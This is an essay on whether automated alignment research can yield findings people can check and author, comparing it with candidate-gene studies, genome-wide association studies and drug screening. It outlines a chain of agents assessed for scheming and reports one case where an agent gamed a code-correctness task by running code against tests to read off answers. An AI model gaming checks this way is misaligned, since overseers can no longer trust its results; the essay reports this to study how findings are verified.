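# Can automated alignment research produce findings humans can author and check?

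## Data-driven research and the plan to automate alignment work

Automated alignment research uses AI agents to propose, run and write up experiments on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. These agents are language models that can write and execute code, read the results and choose their next step with little human direction. They produce experiments much faster than people can read them, so it is unclear whether anyone can still tell which findings are sound, or understands the sound ones well enough to vouch for them. Genetics and drug discovery faced an earlier version of this problem when cheap machinery let researchers test many possibilities at once instead of one idea at a time.

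### Testing one idea and testing everything

Hypothesis-led research starts from a specific idea about a mechanism and tests it. In genetics, this usually meant a candidate-gene study. A researcher who thought that depression involved serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, would pick the gene for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells and compare versions of that one gene in people with and without depression. In drug discovery, the pharmacologist James Black reasoned in the 1960s that histamine must trigger stomach acid through a receptor that existing antihistamines did not block. His team altered the histamine molecule step by step until they had a compound that blocked this receptor, which led to the ulcer drug cimetidine.

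Data-driven research tests a very large set of possibilities in the same way and follows up whatever stands out. In genetics, this is done with genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which now test around a million or more variants across the genome for association with a trait. An early, much smaller GWAS from 2005 compared 96 people who had age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with 50 who did not, at about 116,000 positions. It pointed to the gene for complement factor H, part of the immune system. Researchers did not need to suspect that gene beforehand to find it.

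The equivalent in drug discovery is high-throughput screening. Pfizer's HIV drug maraviroc began in 1997, when the company tested its library of compounds for ones that block CCR5, a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The screen produced a hit, a compound that passes the first threshold of a search, and chemists spent years turning it into a medicine.

Drug companies adopted data-driven research first, from around 1990. By then, robots could pipette samples into plates with 96 and later 384 wells, and gene cloning supplied the target proteins in quantity. Genetics followed about fifteen years later, once it had the human genome sequence, a catalogue of common variants, and the genotyping array, a chip that reads hundreds of thousands of variants from one DNA sample cheaply enough for a study to include thousands of people. Price explains the timing better than the appeal, which was that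 biologists did not have to choose a gene in advance. For most common diseases, they knew too little about the mechanism to choose the right one.

Biologists and philosophers have argued ever since about what to call this. Ratti and Stoeger, in *Large-Scale Biology*, describe molecular biology as typically a small science in which a laboratory leader bets on research strategies, and they count some 30 years of heated discussion about how large projects fit that culture. The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher wrote that "a hypothesis is a liability", because it makes scientists miss what else is in the data, and they recommended "hypothesis-free" exploration. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, agreed that a bad hypothesis is a liability but rejected the rest of their argument.

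The maraviroc story mostly supports Felin and colleagues. Nobody guessed the compound, but Pfizer chose CCR5 because people who lack that protein resist HIV infection, which is clearly a hypothesis about a mechanism. The macular degeneration study also depended on choices about which disease to study, which variants to put on the chip and how strong a signal had to be. "Hypothesis-free" fairly describes how such studies treat the candidates in the search, but it describes the rest of the research poorly.

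Emanuele Ratti reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Big Data Biology*, Ratti (2015) argued that data-driven work fits within the traditional search for mechanisms, against biologists who saw it as a new scientific method that the old one could not absorb. He described two ways it fits. Some studies start with a great many possible causes and eliminate most of them, leaving a short list of mechanistic hypotheses worth developing. Others explore before there is much of a hypothesis to test. Philosophers writing in 2021 thought that genome-wide association studies (GWAS) needed more than this and revised the framework to suit them. The dispute is partly about words, but its practical lesson is that someone always chooses what the search measures, and the search cannot correct that choice.

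### The proposal to automate alignment research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) defines alignment research as work to make artificial general intelligence "aligned with human values and follow human intent". One branch of it, interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. According to the same document, OpenAI's goal was to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems.

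Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at the company, made the fuller case that year. Humans might not be able to find a complete solution unaided, so he proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product", a system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the work of aligning its successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best experts, since it could work faster and try more things in parallel. Most of its ideas would not have to be good either, because Leike thought judging an idea is often easier than having one. People could generate a hundred or even a million proposals with a model and pick out the best themselves, much as drug researchers screen many compounds to find the few worth pursuing.

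The plan then depends on people being able to judge alignment research. Leike argued that automation doesn't make judging harder, because people who cannot recognise a good alignment proposal will not recognise one that a human wrote either. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) supports the minimal-product strategy overall but thinks human and AI proposals differ in this respect. He points out that one often has good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research and not merely to please the reader, and that such evidence is harder to get about an AI. He also notes that humans already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, which is a reason to doubt how well they could judge an AI's.

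OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that meant to build a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both men left. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says such a system could also do safety and alignment research.

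Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, doubt the plan to automate alignment work, but their paper *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) clearly outlines how it would run. Developers build a series of agents, each more capable than the last. They start with Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design evaluations, and they confirm that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and finally produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the evidence of how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that keeping the capability gap between successive agents small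 will make each step manageable.

The human share of the work shrinks over time. Early on, people set the targets and weigh the evidence, while agents optimise against metrics and monitor model outputs for bad behaviour. Later, the agents invent the metrics, propose research directions and increasingly assemble the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

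Each assessment in this chain covers whether the next agent is scheming and, if that agent will do alignment research, whether people will be able to assess its research well enough to judge the agent after that. Small chances of error therefore accumulate along the chain. If each of ten assessments had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were right would be about 60% (0.95^10).

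### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How well people can judge research depends on the kind of task. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, require judgement on which reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone need not make a task hard to supervise. Hardly anyone can specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can easily check whether a picture shows one by looking.

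The problem is hard-to-supervise tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues define as fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and they could safely do so until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and then special relativity in 1905 dislodged the idea.

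Alignment has an unusual number of such tasks because nobody can safely measure what matters. A developer cannot put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see whether it causes any. Researchers instead measure a proxy, such as the result of an honesty test or a probe of the model's internal signals, and judge how well it tracks what they care about. This is less of a problem in ordinary AI engineering, where an engineer who wants a higher benchmark score can train the model, check the score and try again. Even alignment work that seems clear-cut has fuzzy parts. An agent that automatically searches for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, what situation to build and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in judgements like these will get past human reviewers.

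### How far automation has gone

The best-known figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September 2026 to show outsiders how far AI is building its own successors. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with humans on more than 90% of the research work as of August, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time.

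The 26% needs careful handling. It rests on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which splits the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. It is also a company's estimate about itself, and it covers all AI research and development, of which alignment is a small part. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research, and 12% of the power behind research that AI itself carried out. (Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work.)

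METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration is best documented for those tasks, and how much of it carries over to fuzzier work is still open.

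### Five ways to check a finding

A rerun repeats an analysis with the same code and data. It catches invented numbers, missing steps and results that depended on one person's machine. AI has also made it the easiest check to do. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, models have to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A rerun cannot catch a mistake in the code or the data, because it repeats the mistake.

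Replication repeats the study with new data. For an alignment experiment, that might mean training the model again and writing new test questions. Findings that came from luck or the quirks of one sample tend to disappear. But replication doesn't reveal an error that all the studies share, because their results still agree. For example, a hundred readings from a thermometer that reads two degrees high will agree with each other and all be wrong by the same amount.

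A transfer test checks whether a finding holds for a different model, dataset or setting, and exposes methods that work only where they were tuned. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method that agents found carried over to new mathematics and coding tasks but brought no statistically significant improvement on a production model. In later work from Anthropic, a method that agents had found stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. A failed transfer doesn't prove a finding false, since it may be true only in the original setting. A successful transfer can also mislead, because a method will seem to transfer well if the researcher scores every setting with the same faulty proxy.

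People can also evaluate a finding by examining how it was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes this from evaluating the output itself, and expects it to matter more as people become less able to judge outputs directly. A reader who cannot follow string theory, for example, may still trust a textbook on it after learning who wrote it and how. An audit of an AI agent would cover its logs, its code, the experiments it dropped and perhaps its training. Audits are good at finding cheating. In the *Automated Alignment Researchers* experiment, one agent that was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct ran them against tests and read off the answers. A rerun would have returned the same high score. Audits are much less likely to catch honest mistakes that look like sound practice to the auditor. They are also slow, and tens of thousands of agents produce more logs than people can read.

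Formal proof is the strictest of the five. A program checks every step from the axioms to the theorem, so it catches any gap in the reasoning, however long the proof is and whoever or whatever wrote it. But the theorem may not capture the property that matters. Proving that a network's output stays within certain bounds doesn't show that those bounds are enough for safety, and nobody has a definition of honesty that a proof checker could use. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating the alignment research that formal methods or experiments can test. He worries more about conceptual research, which humans check mainly by thinking about it.

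The findings of automated alignment research raise two questions. The first is whether people can check them, by proof checking, replication or other means, well enough to rely on them. The second is whether people can author them, which means being able to explain a finding's basis, defend it against objections and answer for it. These questions are separate because people can check a finding they can't explain. A proof checker can certify a theorem whose proof no living person has followed, and a geneticist can replicate an association many times without knowing what the variant does.

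## Why genome-wide studies replicated and candidate-gene studies did not

Researchers can explain an association at length even when it does not exist. For about twenty years, psychiatric researchers had a detailed account of how a variant of the serotonin transporter gene makes people vulnerable to depression. The account was almost certainly wrong, even though it was plausible and several kinds of experiment agreed with it.

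### The serotonin transporter gene

The variant, called 5-HTTLPR, is a stretch of DNA beside the gene, and it comes in a short and a long version. The short version makes the gene less active. Many antidepressants work by blocking the protein that the gene encodes, so it was reasonable to suspect that the variant was linked to depression. In 1996 researchers reported that depressed people often had an unusual version. Other groups tried to confirm the link, with mixed results.

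Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of life stress on depression*, suggested that the short version harms only people under stress. They took 847 members of a birth cohort in Dunedin, New Zealand, counted the stressful events each person had between the ages of 21 and 26, and assessed depression at 26. The gene made no difference by itself. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with a short copy became depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies.

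The study was careful. The researchers asked people who knew the participants well to report on their symptoms, and got the same pattern. They also checked that the gene and stress after age 21 did not together "predict" depression at 18, which would have meant that something else explained the result. Earlier experiments on mice, monkeys and human brains were consistent with the finding, and the researchers warned against clinical speculation until someone had replicated it. The study's weak point was that only 29 people with two long copies had been through four or more stressful events, so the 17% is about five people.

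By July 2018, the paper had more than 8,000 citations, and other researchers had moved on to studying the mechanism. According to Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a psychiatrist's blog post about the affair, seven studies found that the variant affected activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes negative stimuli. One study linked it to how the amygdala handles ambiguous facial expressions, and another to the amygdala's connections with a region involved in attention. Being able to explain the basis of a finding and defend it against most objections is a large part of authoring it. A specialist could have done both here, but that did not make the finding true.

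Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, retested the old candidate genes with far more data. They searched the literature for genes that had been studied in connection with depression at least ten times, and found 18. They preregistered their main analyses, meaning they filed the plan before running them. The data came from an international consortium and UK Biobank, a large British health study. Sample sizes ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure of depression. The study used eight such measures, including diagnosis, severity and number of episodes, and five measures of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty.

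The serotonin variant had no detectable effect, whether or not people had experienced adversity. Of the 16 variants that Border and colleagues tested individually, only one passed even a lenient threshold, and its effect was so small that a study would need over 100,000 people to detect it reliably. One gene, DRD2, showed an association with depression in the consortium's data but not in UK Biobank. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

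Border and colleagues used a simulation to test the objection, raised by defenders of the candidate genes, that huge studies measure depression crudely. Even if coin tosses had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, their sample would almost certainly have revealed any effect big enough for a study of 1,000 people to have an even chance of finding it. Childhood trauma also raised the odds of depression by about 66% in the same data, so the measures were good enough to detect a real cause.

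Very small effects remain possible. Culverhouse and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, concluded from data on 38,802 people that if stress and the short version do interact, the effect is modest and appears only in limited situations. Their result still rules out anything like a doubling of risk in stressed people generally.

### Why small studies kept finding it

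The older literature looked reliable because most of it reported success. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested for interactions between candidate genes and environments. The median sample was 345 people. Among novel findings, 96% were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. The replication attempts that found nothing had larger samples than those that found something. We would expect this pattern if journals mostly published positive results that arose by chance.

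A sample of 345 people is far too small to reliably detect a single variant's effect on depression. In 2018, the strongest single genetic signal for depression was a variant that raises the odds by about 4%. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect (its statistical power) at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 345 people, the power is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance that a variant with no effect passes the test. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a variant has a real effect.

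Failed replications did not settle the matter either, because researchers could always attribute them to a missing condition. Caspi and colleagues had explained the conflicting early results by stress. Later defenders suggested that the effect depended on the kind of stress or on whether the depression was a first episode, or that a different variant in the same gene was responsible. Any of these explanations could have been true, but each gave researchers another comparison to run, with another one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, and nobody was counting the comparisons across the field.

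Suppose researchers test 1,000 candidate variants, of which 10 really affect the trait, with 10% power and a threshold of 0.05. They will find about 1 of the real variants (10 × 0.1) and get about 50 false positives (990 × 0.05). If they instead test a million variants, of which 1,000 are real, with the same power but a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, they will find about 100 real variants and get an average of 0.05 false positives, or one in every twenty such studies.

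| | 1,000 candidates, threshold 0.05 | 1,000,000 variants, threshold 5×10⁻⁸ | 1,000,000 variants, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real variants | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Power | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| True positives | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| False positives | about 50 | 0.05 | about 50,000 |
| Share of findings that are real | 2% | 99.95% | 0.2% |

If a fraction *r* of the variants is real, the power is *w* and the threshold is *a*, the share of findings that are real is *rw* / (*rw* + (1 − *r*)*a*). The example favors the candidate genes by making a candidate ten times as likely to be real as a random variant, while Border and colleagues found no such advantage. The 2% is also not far from the replication rate in one review. *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* (Pulit, Leusink and colleagues, 2014) cites that review, in which six of 166 candidate associations with more than two follow-up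 studies each replicated, or about 4%.

### What genome-wide studies changed

The most visible change was the significance threshold. Geneticists arrived at 5×10⁻⁸ by dividing 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent tests in a GWAS. A study may cover many more variants than that, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the results for those variants are correlated.

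A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. A study needs about 40 times as many people to have even 10% power at 5×10⁻⁸ as it does at 0.05. For the depression variant above, 80% power at the genome-wide threshold would take roughly 172,000 people, half of them with depression. No single laboratory can recruit that many, so geneticists formed international consortia and pooled their samples. The consortium that found this variant had 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without. Pulit and colleagues count only seven variants that GWAS had linked to complex traits at full significance by the end of 2006. By 2008 there were another 637, and by 2014 more than 6,000.

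Geneticists also made replication a condition of claiming a discovery. In 2007, a working group from two US research institutes published criteria for what counts as replicating an association, and reviewers came to expect a paper to include results from an independent sample. A second sample filters out false positives well because it is used to test only a few associations instead of a million, but it has to be large. In the candidate-gene example, repeating all 51 or so positive results with 10% power would keep, on average, 0.1 true results and about 2.5 false ones, raising the share of real findings from 2% to only about 4%. With 80% power in both rounds, the share would be above 70%. So the many small replication attempts on the serotonin gene could hardly have settled whether its reported association was real.

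Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008), in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, doubted that replication was enough to validate a finding. In one of their examples, 20 of 500,000 variants are real and every study has 90% power. A finding that replicates in three of four follow-up studies has only a 31% chance of being true. The chance is this low because the example uses a significance threshold of 0.05 throughout. If the first study had used 5×10⁻⁸, a single hit would have had about a 99.9% chance of being true before any replication.

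Their other point, that thresholds and large samples protect against chance but not against bias, holds up better. If bias turns one in ten would-be negative results into positive ones, the 31% drops to 0.6%.

Ancestry is the most familiar source of bias in genetics. Suppose a disease is more common in southern Europe because of diet. Any variant that is also more common there will seem to cause the disease, and a larger sample will only strengthen the false signal. In a GWAS, the analyst can correct much of this bias because hundreds of thousands of variants together show where a person's ancestors came from. A study of only one or a few genes lacks this information. Duncan, Cooper and Shen (2018) say in *Robust Findings From 25 Years of PTSD Genetics Research* that correcting for ancestry is impossible with candidate-gene data alone.

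Finally, consortia began to share summary data, meaning the estimated effect and strength of evidence for every variant they tested, including those that showed no association. This makes it much harder to report only the successes. It also lets outsiders ask questions that the original team did not, and Border and colleagues used such data for part of their test.

Outside scrutiny matters because a laboratory mistake can produce false associations that meet even a strict significance threshold. Pulit and colleagues describe a GWAS of long life that used two different genotyping chips and did not correct for the differences between them, which created associations that had nothing to do with longevity. Several geneticists noticed the problem only after publication, and the paper was retracted.

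### Was it the data or the standards?

Genome-wide searches needed a strict threshold and usually large samples to produce reliable findings, so their success doesn't show that searching through everything works better than starting from a hypothesis. At the old threshold, testing a million variants would have produced 50,000 false positives (last column of the table), a far worse literature than the one on candidate genes. Most small early genome-wide studies found little or nothing, though the strict threshold at least kept them from reporting false positives. The 2005 macular degeneration study succeeded with 146 people because its variant had an unusually large effect.

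Later events in genetics are even better evidence. Around 2010, sequencing became cheap enough to read all of a person's genes letter by letter, including rare variants that the chips miss. The search was broader than ever, but the field had not yet agreed on standards for it, and weak claims came back. Pulit and colleagues describe a study in which researchers sequenced all the genes of four people from a family with many cases of multiple sclerosis and picked out one variant. In the rest of the family, 71% of affected and 47% of unaffected members carried it. Among several thousand unrelated people, 0.8% of patients and 0.6% of others did. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers still concluded that the variant modestly raises the risk.

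Other sequencing studies offered a biological mechanism in place of a statistical result, as the amygdala studies did. One implicated two genes in early heart attacks on thin genetic evidence and supported the claim with experiments in mice.

Studies that start from a hypothesis can give reliable results if they test it properly. Border and colleagues ran what was in effect a very large candidate-gene study, and its result is more reliable than any in the literature it examined. Duncan and colleagues also note that researchers had correctly guessed some of the genes involved in substance use, such as ADH1B, which affects drinking. ADH1B encodes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, so that guess rested on much firmer knowledge than anyone had about depression.

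Most of the credit should therefore go to the threshold and the samples, but breadth also helped. It made the ancestry correction possible and turned up variants that nobody would have proposed. It also forced geneticists to account for the number of tests, which is hard to ignore when a chip reads a million variants, whereas a thousand laboratories each testing a favourite gene can all act as if only one test had been run.

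That last advantage does not carry over easily to AI agents that do alignment research. A genotyping chip fixes the list of tests in advance, while an agent looking for a better training method keeps coming up with new things to try, often in response to the last result, so there is no obvious number to divide 0.05 by. If the agent tries a great many methods on a small test set and reports the winners, it is closest to the last column of the table.

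### How often genome-wide findings replicate

GWAS findings replicate very well by the standards of complex-trait genetics. In *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants*, Marigorta and Navarro (2013) collected 299 studies of 28 diseases and examined later attempts to replicate variants first found in Europeans. In other European samples, 155 of 181 attempts (86%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the same version of the variant raised disease risk at a significance threshold of 0.05. Limited statistical power could explain most of the failures. For the 168 attempts whose power they could calculate, they expected 149 successes if every original finding was real, and there were 147.

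The replication rate was lower in other populations. In East Asian samples, 103 of 225 attempts succeeded (46%), rising to 77% among attempts with at least 80% power. In African American samples, 7 of 73 succeeded, and low power does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that most variants on a chip are only markers. People usually inherit a marker together with the nearby causal variant, but how reliably they do so differs between populations. A marker that tracks the causal variant well in Europeans may track it poorly in people of African ancestry, even if the causal variant is the same. Testing a European finding in another population is therefore closer to a transfer test than to a replication.

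Selective reporting could have inflated these numbers. Marigorta and Navarro calculated that chance alone would explain the East Asian successes only if about 4,000 failed attempts had gone unreported. They searched the papers for variants that the studies could have mentioned but didn't, and found 416.

Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues (2024) give a much lower figure when introducing their survey, *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*. They write that only 40% of previously reported associations are rediscovered at genome-wide significance. Nearly all of those associations could still be real, because this test is far harder than the one Marigorta and Navarro used. If a real variant has an even chance of passing the genome-wide threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ in one study, it also has an even chance in a second study of the same size, so half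 of the such variants that pass the first time will fail the second. If the second study only has to find the same effect at 0.05, the chance of success is above 99.9%.

Studies with less power agree even less often. Liu and colleagues point out that two studies with 10% power will both detect a given real variant only 1% of the time, and two with 80% power only 64%. Four large early GWAS of type 2 diabetes shared just a few locations, none of which reached genome-wide significance in all four.

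The "winner's curse" lowers replication rates further. When a variant only just clears a strict threshold, chance has usually inflated its real effect, so the first study tends to overestimate it. Columbia University's *Genome-wide association studies, minus the Winner’s Curse, are shown to be reliable* compares this to a race, where the winner is probably better than the average runner but has probably also had a good day. Researchers who plan a replication around the inflated estimate will recruit too few people.

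Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured how much this matters for traits that vary by degree, such as height. They found 332 papers that had attempted replication, but only 100 gave enough information to check. In those 100, 48% of 1,652 findings replicated at the 0.05 significance level. The published effect sizes implied that 91% would, but correcting for the winner's curse lowered the expected rate to 54%. They then excluded papers that attempted replication in a different ancestry group and papers that misstated how many people they had tested for each variant. In the remaining 39 papers, the corrected estimate predicted that 458 of 707 findings would replicate, and 457 did.

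This is a very close match, but it covers only a minority of the papers, the most carefully reported ones. In *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that the winner's curse often does not fully explain the shortfall, and that differences between the studies account for some of it.

Tkachenko and colleagues compared associations for 679 traits in UK Biobank and FinnGen, a Finnish study of similar size, and counted an association as replicated if it passed a more lenient threshold in the other study. Overall, 6,577 associations replicated and 9,230 did not. The replication rate was 68% for UK Biobank findings tested in FinnGen, but only 34% for FinnGen findings tested in UK Biobank. FinnGen had more patients for many of the diseases, so it could detect effects that UK Biobank would miss, and Finland's unusual population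 history has made some variants common there that are rare elsewhere. The associations that failed to replicate tended to involve rarer variants with smaller effects. Some may well be false, but we cannot tell how many from a comparison like this, particularly because the survey did not correct for the winner's curse.

Replication has since become harder because consortia pool all the available data to get the largest possible discovery sample, which leaves no independent sample of adequate size. In *Model-based assessment of replicability for genome-wide association meta-analysis*, McGuire, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proposed checking whether the studies inside the pool agree with each other. They applied this to research on smoking and drinking with up to 1.2 million participants, and judged 529 of 556 published signals more than 99% likely to replicate. They also found that one association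 with taking up smoking depended almost entirely on a single outlying study, while the others showed almost no effect. The comparison exposed this error because only one study had it, but would have missed a shared error like the one that went unnoticed for years in mistaken evidence that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller.

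## Why faster drug screening did not yield more drugs

A genome-wide study measures the trait itself in people. Drug researchers cannot give a million compounds to patients, so they screen them using a proxy, such as whether a compound blocks an enzyme in a plastic well. The strict thresholds and large samples that worked in genetics do little to correct for a proxy that is wrong in the same way every time.

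### From a library to a confirmed hit

A high-throughput screen needs a target, usually a protein that researchers believe drives a disease, and a library of compounds, sometimes millions of them. Researchers design an assay, a test in which something measurable (often light) changes when a compound acts on the target. Robots put a little of each compound into its own well, add the other ingredients and measure the change.

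Before the screen, the team runs the assay on wells where it already knows the right answer. Positive controls contain something that definitely acts on the target, and negative controls do not. The usual measure of how well the assay separates them is the Z′ factor, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 1999:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average signals of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations. If the negative controls average 100 units with a standard deviation of 6, and the positive controls average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, Z′ is 1 − 27/90 = 0.7. An assay with no noise would score 1. According to *Facile high-throughput forward chemical genetic screening*, a score above 0.5 indicates an excellent assay and a score below 0 indicates an unacceptable one.

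The team then tests the whole library, often only once per compound, and follows up the hits. *A drug repurposing screen identifies hepatitis C antivirals* reports a search for compounds that block an enzyme of the COVID-19 virus. A compound counted as a hit if its score was at least two standard deviations from the average in the right direction. If scores followed a bell curve and no compound worked, about 2.3% would still pass, or 23,000 in a library of a million. The researchers therefore retested compounds at ten concentrations, three times each. A real inhibitor should have more effect at higher doses. Compounds that pass this kind of test are confirmed hits, and chemists can start modifying them.

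A high Z′ shows only that the assay's positive and negative controls give clearly different signals. A compound may still change the signal without acting on the target, and blocking the target may not help patients.

### False hits with a common cause

Suppose a library of 1,000,000 compounds contains 100 that act on the target. The assay detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so the screen produces 80 true hits and about 5,000 false ones. The team then runs the hits through a second assay with the same error rates. If the two assays' errors are independent, 64 true hits and about 25 false ones remain. But if half the false hits also trigger the second assay, about 2,500 false ones remain.

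| | True hits | False hits | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first assay | 80 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| After a second assay with independent errors | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| After a second assay, if 1% of false hits fool both | 64 | 75 | 46% |
| After a second assay, if half of false hits fool both | 64 | about 2,500 | 2.5% |

Even when a shared weakness lets only 1% of the false hits pass both assays, those hits outnumber the ones that pass by chance two to one. In the last case, adding a third assay with the same weakness would make the results slightly worse, because it would miss about 13 more true hits and still pass the 2,500 false ones. That would leave a set in which 2% of the hits are real.

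Chemists know of many compounds that cause shared errors like this. In 2010, Baell and Holloway described "pan-assay interference compounds", or PAINS, which kept appearing as hits in screens that used the same light-based detection method, even though the targets were unrelated. *Activity artifacts in drug discovery and different facets of compound promiscuity* lists several ways they produce false hits. Some react with the protein, some remove metal ions that an enzyme needs, and some are coloured and distort the light signal.

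These compounds make up a much larger share of a library's hits than of the library itself. *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* reports a search of about 225,700 compounds for inhibitors of a fungal enzyme. Chemical structures associated with interference appeared in 6% of the library but 24% of the 1,587 hits. A compound with such a structure was therefore about five times as likely to look active as one without.

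Chemists still use Baell and Holloway's list of 480 suspicious structures to filter libraries, but the filter is itself a proxy. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* found such structures in 12 drugs, about 3% of those on the list of essential medicines, so a company that discarded every flagged compound would lose some good drugs. *Choose and Use Your Chemical Probe Wisely to Explore Cancer Biology* recommends confirming activity with an "orthogonal" assay, one that detects it in a different way. A coloured compound that distorts a light signal will do so again if the team repeats the same assay, but its colour should not affect an instrument that weighs molecules.

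### Fewer drugs per dollar

The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. If companies had mainly lacked the capacity to test compounds, robots should have greatly increased that number. Scannell and his colleagues named the trend "Eroom's law" in 2012. As Scannell explains in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the rapid improvement of computer chips.

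The tools of drug discovery improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that, by the end of the 1990s, new synthesis methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. High-throughput screening had also become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s.

Approvals per dollar fell because spending rose while the number of approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010. This decline began about forty years before robots were used for screening, so screening is not to blame for it. A huge increase in screening throughput did not reverse the decline, but nobody can say how many drugs companies would have found without that increase.

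Faster screening did not yield more drugs partly because most of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that fail, and failures are most expensive in human trials. Cheaper screening saves little unless it also improves the candidates that reach those trials, and it apparently did not. In the years before 2011, the success rate in Phase II trials, which are usually the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, fell from 28% to 18%. The most common reason for failure was that the drug did not work well enough.

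### Why a better proxy can beat a faster search

Scannell and Bosley built a model to explain why such large gains in efficiency had so little effect. Its central quantity is predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation between candidates' scores on a proxy and their results in patients. A correlation of 1 means the proxy ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it is useless.

In the model, every candidate has a score on the proxy and a true performance in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the predictive validity determines how closely they are related. The company takes forward the candidates whose scores pass a threshold. Testing more candidates lets it set a higher threshold and still have some left. The table gives the share of selected candidates that would succeed in patients, assuming that 1% of all candidates would.

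| Predictive validity | Top 1 in 1,000 selected | Top 1 in 10,000 selected | Top 1 in 100,000 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 8.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

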